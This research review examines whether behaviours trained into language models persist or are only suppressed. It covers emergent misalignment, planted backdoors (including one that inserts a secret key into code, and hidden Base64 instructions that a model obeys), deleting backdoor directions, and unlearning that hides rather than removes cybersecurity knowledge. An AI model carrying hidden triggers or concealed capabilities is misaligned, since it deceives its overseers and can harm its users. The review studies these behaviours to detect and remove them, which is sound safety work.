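Dubiński and colleagues looked for misbehaviour that ordinary tests would miss. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Afterwards it gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. When a system prompt told it to write its answers as a Python string, like the code in its earlier training, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

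Little of the misbehaviour remains, since 0.41 percent is about ten of the 2,400 answers produced by asking eight questions 100 times in each of three training runs. Models fine-tuned on insecure code also tend to be more misaligned in coding contexts from the start, so the misbehaviour may have lasted longer there because it began stronger. Exposure also offers a simple explanation, because ordinary conversations evoke the broad trait and training on them corrects it, but they hardly ever look like a Python template.

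The contrast is much larger when harmful and harmless examples are mixed in one dataset:

| Training data for GPT-4o | Test | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversation | Standard questions, with or without the coding prompt | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary conversation | The same | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
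| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | Being bored on a road trip or a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |

In these cases the model never had to lose a broad trait, because the harmless examples taught it from the beginning where to behave well, so the cases are better evidence of how traits are learned than of how they persist. They also qualify the finding that models prefer the general solution, since a fairly small share of ordinary conversation was enough to make the misbehaviour depend on context. Mixing worked less well for Soligo's team, perhaps because good and bad advice look more alike than code and conversation do.

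The choice of harmless data seems to matter for prevention as well. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, by Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, compares four safeguards that a company could apply while customers fine-tune its models, including a KL penalty. Mixing in general examples that an aligned model and a misaligned one predict very differently worked best overall. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that such a defence should also be tested with prompts that resemble the harmful data.

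### Removing the documents responsible

A developer could remove the examples that teach a behaviour and retrain the model, instead of training the behaviour away. In 2026, researchers tried this with a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open language model. They took a version that had not yet had its assistant training, fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, and looked at behaviours that became more common, such as presenting both sides of an issue, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and using bold type.

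The researchers scored every example for its likely contribution to each habit, using four families of methods. One estimated influence from gradients, and another used scores from a second language model. They then removed the 10 or 25 percent of examples with the highest scores and repeated the fine-tuning. For most habits, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random, though refusing harmful requests was the main exception.

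Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also brought out many of the habits. The researchers guess that the model had already learned them in earlier training, and that almost any assistant-like data brings them out. If so, no small group of examples is responsible. The model also used bold as often as before when they deleted all bold formatting from the training data. This is their most striking result, but it is less certain, because a reader who informally repeated the experiment found that deleting bold from the right examples did reduce its use.

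The same methods worked well on emergent misalignment. The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, and the trained model gave misaligned answers 18.7 percent of the time. Removing 6,000 examples at random lowered this to 13.9 percent, while removing the 6,000 that the second language model scored highest lowered it to zero. Emergent misalignment is at least as broad as a habit of using bold type, so breadth alone can't explain why some habits are hard to filter out. The financial advice introduced something new from a clearly separate source, whereas the assistant habits probably had many sources, including training that the researchers didn't change.

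## Reused features, and the difference between suppression and removal

Later training that changes what a language model does usually leaves most of the model's internal mechanisms in place, because the new task relies on them too. A behaviour can therefore disappear while nearly everything that produced it remains, and a short round of retraining may bring it back. This may be another reason that behaviours built on simple features persist, since those features are often widely used. But later training can keep a feature and still reverse the behaviour built on it, or even destroy the feature if there is an easier way to solve the new task.

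### What an internal feature is

For each token, a language model holds a list of several thousand numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads these numbers and adds to them, and the final values determine the next token. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents in these numbers, such as "this is about law" or "the speaker is angry". Many features seem to correspond to directions, which are fixed patterns of numbers that the model adds in larger or smaller amounts.

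Much of what a layer adds comes from its neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what each neuron contributes:

new residual stream = old residual stream + activation × the neuron's fixed pattern

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and those neurons generally represent related concepts.

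### Why later training should protect shared features

Suppose a developer trains this model to stop naming password-cracking tools, using data that also contain ordinary questions about the Bible. Disabling the "John" neuron would help stop the model from naming the tools but raise the loss on the Bible questions. Training will therefore tend to keep the neuron and change something else, such as what activates it.

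The same reasoning applies to any feature the new task uses. If noise damages the feature, the new task's loss goes up and the next few training steps repair it. If the new task doesn't use the feature, the damage stays and weight decay slowly shrinks what is left. Although high curvature in the old task's loss makes a behaviour fragile, as in Ung and colleagues' account of forgetting, high curvature in the new task's loss protects the features both tasks share.

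On this account, a feature survives because the new task uses it. Simplicity helps only indirectly, because simple features such as language, topic and tone are useful for almost any text.

The protection also doesn't cover how the model uses a feature. An assistant that insults its users has to represent which words are insulting. It needs the same feature to avoid those words, so politeness training keeps the feature and reverses the behaviour.

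### Counting letters

The best-known version of this idea comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), who proposed in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an existing ability and leaves the ability itself almost unchanged. To know exactly what a model could do before fine-tuning, they used tasks with a known procedure, such as counting how often a letter occurs in a string. They wrote the procedure directly into the weights of some models with a tool called Tracr, and trained small transformers to learn it from strings produced by an artificial grammar.

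In pre-training, the models learned mainly to count a's. In the most lopsided version, 99.9 percent of the counting examples involved counting a's and 0.1 percent involved counting b's. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to count b's for 10,000 steps, with a step size one tenth or one hundredth of that used in pre-training. In some runs, every string contained exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

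Models trained on the lopsided version took this shortcut. They counted b's well only in strings that kept the pattern, and their accuracy on a's soon collapsed. On an ordinary test, they seemed to have lost the older skill.

The ability to count a's survived fine-tuning with the smaller step size. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons afterwards restored the counting of a's and made the counting of b's worse. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could also still read off the number of a's. However, the researchers chose which neurons to delete by their effect on counting a's, so the deletion method requires knowing which ability to look for.

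They then retrained the models to count a's, and did the same with a comparison model that had first learned to count b's.

| Model | Retraining steps until it counted a's well |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained on a mixture of a's and b's, then fine-tuned on b's | 100 to 1,000 |
| Pre-trained almost entirely on a's, then fine-tuned on b's | About 3,000 |
| Comparison model | 4,500, and only with the larger step size |

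Some revivals were strikingly fast, but those in the middle row were slower. Deleting a few neurons was enough to bring the skill back in these models, yet gradient descent needed two thirds as many steps as it did for the comparison model. A skill can be almost intact and still take a while to return, because gradient descent has to locate and undo the wrapper first.

The Tracr models provide a direct test of whether using a feature protects it. Transformers gather information from other positions in the text through attention, and the original program made every position attend to the a's. After fine-tuning with the small step size, the models still did so. With the larger step size, they kept this pattern only when the number of a's helped in counting b's, a shortcut that made the new task depend on attending to a's.

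### Stories without twists

Jain and colleagues repeated the retraining test with small language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The table compares the share of stories with a twist for the fine-tuning method that suppressed twists most and for a model that had never trained on twists.

| | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
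|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained away, larger step size | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists trained away, smaller step size | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three models started at the same level, so a behavioural test could not have distinguished them. After 300 steps, the models that had once written twists were well ahead. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories, and the smaller gaps mean little.

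A milder method only filtered twists out of the fine-tuning data, and 44 or 69 percent of stories still had them, depending on the step size. Leaving a behaviour out of the data reduced it much less than training against it did.

### Knowledge that unlearning hides

Work on larger models has mostly supported the wrapper idea. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original models. They found that fine-tuning had reused neuron functions from pre-training, both in models with backdoors and in models with emergent misalignment. *Watch the Weights* (2025) subtracts a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version. The strongest directions of the difference correspond to newly trained behaviours, so a few directions seem to contain much of what fine-tuning added.

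The most practical test concerns unlearning, training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the main figures. The researchers tested 23 unlearned models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. When the models had to choose a letter from A to D, some scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full answers. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

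The unlearning methods hid the knowledge in two ways. Some trained the model to disrupt its own calculations whenever it read text about cybersecurity. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal note from 2024, had already described this for one method, which adds junk to the residual stream when the subject is hazardous. Removing the junk mostly reversed the unlearning. For two other methods, 凤凰网 reports that removing a single direction from the model's internal activity raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent.

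The remaining methods blocked the answer near the output. The right answer seemed to form about halfway through the layers, and later layers then suppressed it. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

Retraining leads to a similar conclusion. In a 2024 experiment, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they had supposedly lost, then tested them on others that nobody could deduce from the first set. Accuracy on these returned to 88 percent of its level before unlearning, so the models must have kept the facts all along.

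The models that disrupt their own calculations do so in response to text about cybersecurity, so the suppression is itself a conditional behaviour. If conditional behaviours fade under later training, as the simplicity argument predicts, this kind of safeguard should fade too, and the knowledge it suppresses should come back.

### A shortcut that erased earlier features

Fine-tuning can also destroy what a network has learned, even when the fine-tuning data still contain all of it. Masarczyk, Trzciński and Ostaszewski (2023), in *On consequences of finetuning on data with highly discriminative features*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs, until the classifiers made no errors on the training images. They then added a small square that identified the class to the corner of each image, and trained for another 160 epochs. The photographs and labels otherwise stayed the same,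 so nothing in the new data contradicted what the networks had learned.

The networks soon relied on the squares alone. On ordinary photographs without squares, their accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The same thing happened to larger networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a much bigger image collection. Even adding the squares to a modest share of the images caused some forgetting.

This loss involved more than a wrapper. The internal activity produced by ordinary photographs had changed in almost every layer, and it occupied far fewer independent directions than before. When the researchers removed the squares and retrained a network on the original photographs, it learned more slowly than a new network and did not reach the same accuracy in the same number of epochs, so its savings were negative by the relearning measure. The changes in internal activity are better evidence of erasure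 than the slow relearning, which could also mean that the network had become worse at learning anything.

The outcome may differ from that of the letter-counting models because their shortcut, counting the a's and adding one, depends on the old skill, so training preserved that skill. Reading the colour of a square uses none of the features the network had learned for recognising cats and lorries. Once the square gave the answer, damage to those features no longer raised the loss, so training no longer preserved them.

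That explains why nothing repaired the features, but not what damaged them, since the networks began the second stage with almost no training error. Large training steps probably caused the damage. Masarczyk and colleagues kept their original training settings, while Jain and colleagues fine-tuned with steps 10 or 100 times smaller than in pre-training and found more damage with the larger steps. Most fine-tuning of language models uses small steps, so complete erosion is probably uncommon, but a long run on data where a simple cue reveals the answer could come closer to it.

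Feature erosion complicates the simplicity argument. The networks had learned the older features and trained on them for 160 epochs, yet these features eroded when a simpler one was introduced. A preference for simple features therefore protects a behaviour only until a simpler alternative appears in training.

### Deleting a backdoor's direction

If a backdoor needed complicated machinery, no single edit should be able to switch it off. In October 2026, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, reported that deleting one direction from each of a series of layers is often enough. They found the direction as in activation steering, by comparing a model's planted responses to triggered prompts with its normal responses to ordinary ones. After a small adjustment, this gives a direction b of length 1. To stop a layer from adding anything along b, they could replace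 its table of output weights W with

W − b (b · W)

This simple version also damages the model's refusals of harmful requests, because the backdoor direction overlaps with several directions that the model uses to refuse. The researchers therefore took u, the part of b at right angles to those refusal directions, and used

W − u (b · W) / |u|²

The new table still adds nothing along b, since b · u equals |u|². It also leaves the refusal directions unchanged, since u has no component along them. Each edit slightly changes the input to later layers, so the full method corrects for the resulting drift.

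They tried this on two models with 4 billion weights. The six backdoors combined two kinds of trigger with three responses: an insult, a stock refusal, and a secret key inserted into code. The table gives the average attack success rate.

| | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any defence | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| After deleting the direction | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| After fine-tuning on ordinary prompts and answers | 69.3% | 65.4% |
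| After fine-tuning on the same data with the trigger added to every prompt | 29.4% | 29.6% |

The last row does not show how much the results differed between behaviours. The training cut the insult and the stock refusal to 1 percent or less but left the code backdoor at 84 to 92 percent. The code backdoor acts only when the trigger accompanies a request for code. Every training prompt contained the trigger, but the prompts were general instructions, and few are likely to have asked for code. The code backdoor had the most complex condition of the three behaviours and lasted best. This result fits the view that behaviours last when their conditions seldom arise in training, rather than the view that simpler behaviours last longer.

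The overlap with refusal is also evidence that backdoors reuse existing features. In one test on Gemma, deleting the backdoor direction without protecting refusals raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the full method, which protects them. The backdoor that produces a stock refusal was the hardest to delete, presumably because its response relies on the features the edit is designed to protect.

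### How simple a single direction is

These results suggest that a conditional behaviour can be simple inside a model, at least at the point where the trigger affects the response. They provide less evidence about how the model recognises the trigger. The standard edit applies to layers 12 to 34, so any recognition in earlier layers survives it, just as trigger recognition outlasted the planted action in some of the earlier experiments. Kim and colleagues leave open whether an edited model could relearn its backdoor, so the edit may suppress the backdoor rather than remove it.

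The planting method may also have made these backdoors unusually simple. Kim and colleagues planted most of them with LoRA adapters, which here restricted changes in each table of weights to eight directions. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that the planting method matters a good deal. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. Within each group, they adjusted the training until the models showed the quirk about equally often, then tried to identify it from the models' internal activity.

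Quirks mixed into a model's original preference training were often harder to identify than quirks added afterwards, and quirks learned by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still. These differences varied with the quirk and the technique, and a behaviour that is hard to identify may still be easy to delete. But a backdoor added late, by short and narrow fine-tuning, is probably close to the best case for a single-direction account.

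A more basic objection is that an effective steering direction is weak evidence that the model has one matching feature. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on its strength. Hewitt also found two directions that each steer towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task. Deleting a direction could also affect other behaviours that use it at different strengths, and the tests might not cover them.

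### Looking for the direction without the trigger

Kim and colleagues had to know the trigger to find the direction. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried to switch off backdoors without knowing the trigger, by pushing the internal activity of 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion weights along a direction. One direction came from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect hidden backdoors, and it worked no better than random directions. No single push disabled the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them, although a direction built from the trigger worked better.

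The two studies are compatible, although one deleted directions from the weights and the other shifted activations along them. In a residual stream of several thousand numbers, a random direction is almost at right angles to the backdoor's direction, so a random shift has little effect on the backdoor. Even a behaviour that is simple for someone who knows the trigger can be very hard for anyone else to find.

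Other searches have had the same difficulty. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows what the backdoor does but not what triggers it. They learned directions that produce the backdoor behaviour, then used them to work out the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports that some techniques can flag a poisoned model, but none reliably reveals the backdoor itself.

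Clean training has a similar limitation if ordinary prompts produce almost no activity along the backdoor's direction. Even a backdoor that consists of one simple direction can then survive the training.

### Which behaviours are only hidden

The behaviours most likely to be suppressed rather than removed are those that rely on features the model needs for other tasks. A useful assistant has to understand insults, lies and insecure code, if only to recognise them. Training can make it polite, honest and careful, but can't remove that understanding without making it worse at its job. Most broad dispositions belong in this group. They may be quick to suppress and quick to return, so the same trait could look easy to remove when tested straight after safety training but hard to remove when tested after further fine-tuning.

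Facts and skills that a model loses in a short round of fine-tuning with small steps are probably hidden too, particularly if the model has only stopped giving the answer in the expected form. *weight diff svd for llm monitoring* reports that in three unlearned models, directions in the weight changes could still be used to detect when a prompt drew on the "unlearned" content, with an accuracy of 36 to 95 percent and false alarms in about 2 percent of cases. This shows that the models still recognise the subject, but not that they can answer questions about it.

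Backdoors are harder to classify. The planted response often uses ordinary abilities, such as writing German, but no other task depends on the link between an arbitrary trigger and that response. If later training breaks the link, nothing in ordinary use would rebuild it. But Sanderson and colleagues' models relearned a deactivated backdoor more readily than models that had never had one, so some of the link had probably survived.

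If a model relearns a behaviour faster than it would learn it from scratch, this can reveal that the behaviour was hidden rather than removed. But slow relearning doesn't prove removal, because the behaviour could remain behind a wrapper that is slow to undo, or the model could have lost some of its general ability to learn.

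## How much training stood behind the behaviour, and when it came

A suppressed behaviour may return quickly because far more training went into producing it than into suppressing it. If so, the amount of earlier training, and perhaps its timing, could be a better predictor of durability than simplicity. This would explain why behaviours that researchers plant by brief fine-tuning often fade even when they are simple. The amount of training is less reliable as a general predictor, because the same amount can produce a lasting or short-lived tendency, depending on what post-training rewards.

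### Why the larger dataset might win

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "elasticity" to mean a post-trained model's tendency to move back towards its pre-trained behaviour when further fine-tuning disturbs it. The paper's theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. If the model gives the next token a probability p, an ideal code can store that token in −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one eighth takes three bits. A dataset takes fewer bits to store when the model fits it better, so lowering the training loss amounts to shortening the code.

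Let n₁ be the amount of pre-training data, n₂ the much smaller amount of post-training data, and n₃ the still smaller amount in a later round of fine-tuning. In the theory, the model's probability for any answer is a blend of the probabilities in the three datasets, weighted by size:

p = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Ji and colleagues conclude that as n₃ grows, the model's fit to each of the two older datasets changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size, much as a stiff spring stretches less than a weak one under the same force. If a model had 550 billion tokens of pre-training and 4 billion of post-training, a small disturbance would change its fit to the post-training data roughly 140 times as much as its fit to the pre-training data. The result does not include the complexity of what the model learns from the data.

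The proof assumes that the probabilities of different answers follow a Pareto distribution (a few answers are very common and most are rare) with the same parameters for every dataset. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the main limitation of their theory. The theory also has the model fit all three datasets together, so it accounts for how much training a behaviour had but not for the order in which the training came.

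The inverse proportion also follows from a simpler argument. A model that fits both older datasets as well as it can sits at the bottom of a valley in their combined loss, n₁L₁ + n₂L₂, where L₁ and L₂ are the average losses. A small step away from the bottom leaves the combined loss almost unchanged, so

n₁ × change in L₁ ≈ − n₂ × change in L₂

The loss on the smaller dataset changes more, as in the theorem, but one loss rises while the other falls. Ji and colleagues conclude that the fit to both datasets gets worse. This argument contradicts that conclusion for small disturbances, even under their own assumptions. If the simpler argument is right, new data can easily strengthen or weaken a behaviour with little training behind it, depending on what the data contain.

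### Resistance and rebound

One of Ji and colleagues' two tests of elasticity looked for "resistance". They fine-tuned pre-trained models and saved a snapshot after each third of the data. They then trained the first snapshot to imitate the second one's answers, and the second to imitate the first one's. If a model resists leaving its pre-trained state, moving the second snapshot back towards the first should be easier than moving the first towards the second.

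In all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models, three datasets and three pairs of snapshots, the training loss was lower when a model was trained back towards an earlier snapshot than when it was trained forward towards a later one. For the smallest model and a set of general instructions, the loss was 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward. Some gaps were negligible, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 on questions that test truthfulness. The two directions also involve different texts, so the loss may have been lower going back only because the earlier snapshots' answers were easier to predict.

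In a test for "rebound", researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour (positive film reviews or safe answers), and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more good examples started out better, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The decline then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in versions of one small model that had been pre-trained for longer. The pattern was similar when the bad examples came first, so the effect was not simply a tendency towards bad behaviour.

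Up to ten times as much training made the behaviour less durable, which is a problem for measuring durability by counting examples. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the extra examples having moved the model further from its pre-trained state. Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation, because the later data opposed the behaviour and the linear theory already predicts a fast drop that levels off. But that theory doesn't explain why the models trained on more good examples ended up worse.

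### Tendencies set in pre-training

A cleaner test of elasticity would use later training that doesn't reward the opposite behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Alignment Pretraining*, after varying what models read about AI during pre-training. Their models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining.

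The researchers trained one model on the ordinary mix of documents and a second on that mix with most documents about AI removed. For other models, they added artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems facing high-stakes choices behaved either badly or well. Some versions had these documents only in midtraining, and others only in an extra billion tokens at the end.

All the models then had the same post-training, on about 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers tested them before and after with 2,671 questions, each offering one acceptable and one harmful action. For example, a model might choose between building a successor loyal to its developers and one loyal to itself. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action when the prompt told them they were an AI.

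| Documents about AI | Artificial tokens | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | None | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Mostly removed | None | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Bad behaviour added in midtraining | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Bad behaviour added at the end | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 12.4% |
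| Good behaviour added in midtraining | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Good behaviour added at the end | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 14.4% |

The good tendency mostly survived post-training. When the documents appeared throughout pre-training, 81 percent of the gap between the model trained on them and the ordinary model remained. When a tenth as many documents were added late, the gap was wider at first, but only 54 to 61 percent of it remained. This fits the view that early and plentiful training makes a tendency last.

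The bad tendency followed a different pattern. About a quarter of its effect survived when the documents came late. When the documents appeared throughout pre-training, the model ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

The good and bad documents matched closely in number, timing and form, and neither tendency is obviously simpler. So neither the amount of training nor simplicity explains why the good tendency lasted so much better. The most likely reason is that post-training rewards good behaviour and so works against only the bad tendency. It did so partly indirectly, because the safety examples were mostly about users' harmful requests, not about an AI trying to gain power itself. Each mix also had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due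 to chance.

### Harmless training with and without a rebound

Tice and colleagues next fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. If the models were elastic, they should have moved back towards the rates they had before post-training. They stayed close to their post-training rates, and the researchers report no evidence of elasticity.

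The model that had read about bad behaviour throughout is the most informative case, because post-training had cut its rate of bad behaviour from 51 to 27 percent, leaving plenty of room for a rebound. Post-training had hardly changed the model that had read about good behaviour, so that model had little to return to. But the test may have disturbed the models very little, because they had seen the multiple-choice questions in midtraining and the exercises came from the same collection as the post-training data.

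Other harmless data can cause some drift towards the pre-trained state. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two chatbots on 3,000 harmless examples picked from a set of 15,000. They compared examples with the largest gradients, which change the weights most, against examples with medium gradients. The large-gradient examples left both models closer to their pre-trained versions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence from the pre-trained model was 0.51 with large gradients and 0.68 with medium ones. For Qwen2.5 7B, attacks drew out harmful answers 18 percent of the time after large-gradient training, compared with 6 percent after medium-gradient training and 2 percent before either.

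This gives elasticity modest support. But every dataset had the same number of examples, so dataset size cannot explain the difference. The kind of answer the new data required mattered a good deal. The large gradients came mainly from tasks that required very short answers, where these chatbots would normally have answered at length.

De la Fuente and Conmy report a clearer case in which extra training protected a behaviour. They took two released versions of Qwen3-32B that had learned from principles about impermanence to avoid self-interested misconduct, such as copying themselves out of a company's control. One version had learned this only from fine-tuning examples. The other had first been trained on artificial documents about the principles. Both versions were then trained on the original model's answers to generic instructions. At the worst point, the first version had lost 88 percent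 of the effect and the second 39 percent.

Each version was run only once, and the documents differ from the fine-tuning examples in kind as well as number. The documents may have protected the behaviour by explaining the reasons for it. In the rebound experiment, by contrast, adding more examples of the same kind didn't help.

### Damage after long pre-training

Springer and colleagues found that longer pre-training can make a model more fragile, whereas elasticity predicts that it should make pre-trained behaviour harder to change. They tested very small models, and also gave the same kind of instruction tuning to versions of OLMo-1B, a model with 1 billion weights, saved at different points in its pre-training. Before tuning, the versions with more pre-training performed better. After tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower on a test of following instructions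 than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and it also did worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. A related model with 7 billion weights showed no such reversal up to 3 trillion tokens.

One possible reason comes from their two-layer network. In this network, a feature that pre-training has not yet reached stays at zero throughout fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't harm it. Each feature the network learns in pre-training is one more that fine-tuning can disturb.

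This partly agrees with the rebound experiment, where models with longer pre-training also reacted more strongly to a given amount of fine-tuning. That greater sensitivity could explain the steeper first drop that Ji and colleagues attribute to a stronger pull from pre-training.

Evidence conflicts on whether more pre-training protects what a model learned from it. Under the inverse rule, fine-tuning should reduce a model's fit to its pre-training data less when that dataset is larger. Springer and colleagues found that it reduced the fit more when the size of the fine-tuning steps stayed the same. Total training is therefore a poor guide to durability when comparing different models. Within the same model, pre-trained behaviour could still be more durable than post-trained behaviour, and elasticity is about that comparison. Developers can also limit the damage with smaller steps, though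 the model may then learn the new task less well.

### A false belief that faded

The best evidence that the amount of training predicts how hard a behaviour is to remove comes from behaviours planted with little training. In June 2026, researchers tested how well several planted behaviours survived ordinary fine-tuning. A 70-billion-weight model had learned from 43,000 examples to obey instructions hidden in the prompt in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Fine-tuning on just 500 generic instruction examples reduced how often it obeyed from about 82 percent of the time to about 8 percent, even though its original training had also included some 430,000 ordinary chat examples.

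The condition was complex, so this loss fits the simplicity argument. But simpler behaviours also faded. Another model had learned never to say the word "smile", but after training on 4,000 generic examples, it said the word in 175 of 200 conversations designed to bring it up. A third model flattered its users in 22 of 25 replies before fine-tuning and in none afterwards. The flattery may have disappeared because every plain answer in the new data trained against it, which would fit the exposure explanation. Fine-tuning also did more general damage, since the model now gave 1985 as the year the Berlin Wall fell.

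In the most instructive case, researchers trained a model on documents claiming that the singer Ed Sheeran won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. Generic fine-tuning then cut the rate at which the model expressed this false belief from 77 to 29 percent over 48 questions. Neither simplicity nor exposure would have predicted this drop. The simplicity argument predicts that the belief would last, because it has no trigger and takes one sentence to state. Exposure predicts the same, because generic instructions contain almost nothing about Sheeran's sporting career.

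The model's brief training on the false claims explains this better. The documents came late and contradicted what the model had learned about Sheeran and the Olympics in pre-training. By contrast, in the experiment with four planted behaviours, false beliefs planted during pre-training were still measurable after two stages of post-training. The comparison is loose, because that experiment counted even a small shift in probability as survival.

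Part of the drop may come from the choice of later data. Another model had written the generic answers, and imitating an unfamiliar style can require large changes to the weights. Training on the model's own answers might weaken the behaviour less, though de la Fuente and Conmy used such answers and still removed most of the behaviour from the version without extra documents.

### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

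Late, narrow training also changes a model in an unusual way, which may help explain why its effects fade. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, each with a planted behaviour. They fed random web text to each model and to its original version, and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first few tokens. This difference revealed the planted behaviour even though the text was unrelated to it. For example, when they translated the difference into words for a model trained on false facts about baking, they got terms such as "culinary".

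An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general aim of the fine-tuning in 91 percent of the planted models. An agent that could only question the models did so in 39 percent, even with ten times as many questions. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind.

Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by favouring baking whatever the context. Removing this constant bias made the planted models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. In two of the three models tested, it also improved predictions of ordinary text.

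That second result is relevant to persistence, which the study did not measure. If a constant bias raises the loss on ordinary text, almost any broad later training will tend to weaken it, so a very simple, untriggered change can be the first to disappear.

The traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data. Even one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts made a large difference. In some models, notably a small Llama, the false belief also weakened, so part of what looked like a firmly learned belief may have depended on the traces.

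### Planted behaviours as stand-ins

Much of the evidence on backdoors and broad misalignment comes from "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given an unusual behaviour. Most of them acquired the behaviour in a short, late round of fine-tuning. A behaviour that arises in ordinary training may have far more examples behind it, spread over many subjects and mixed with everything else the model learned, so it could easily be harder to train away than a planted one.

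A planted behaviour could also be easier to find, as Szablewski and colleagues often found with quirks added late in training, so a method that detects or removes it may fail on a natural one.

The forum post *three types of model organism* distinguishes models built to make a problem as hard as possible from models meant to show how a fault could arise naturally. A planted behaviour that survives later training shows that survival is possible. One that fades is much weaker evidence that natural behaviours would fade too, unless there is good reason to think the planted one was at least as hard to remove.

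Weakened general ability also makes it harder to interpret how long a planted behaviour lasts. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes pairs of models that show a planted behaviour about equally often, although one of each pair has lost much of its fluency. Later training may repair the damaged model and erase the planted behaviour at the same time. In de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment, harmless training raised scores on difficult science questions while it wore the behaviour away. Before drawing conclusions from how long a behaviour lasts, researchers would need to check that the model had kept its general ability, and to try planting the same behaviour with training data as varied as a developer would normally use.
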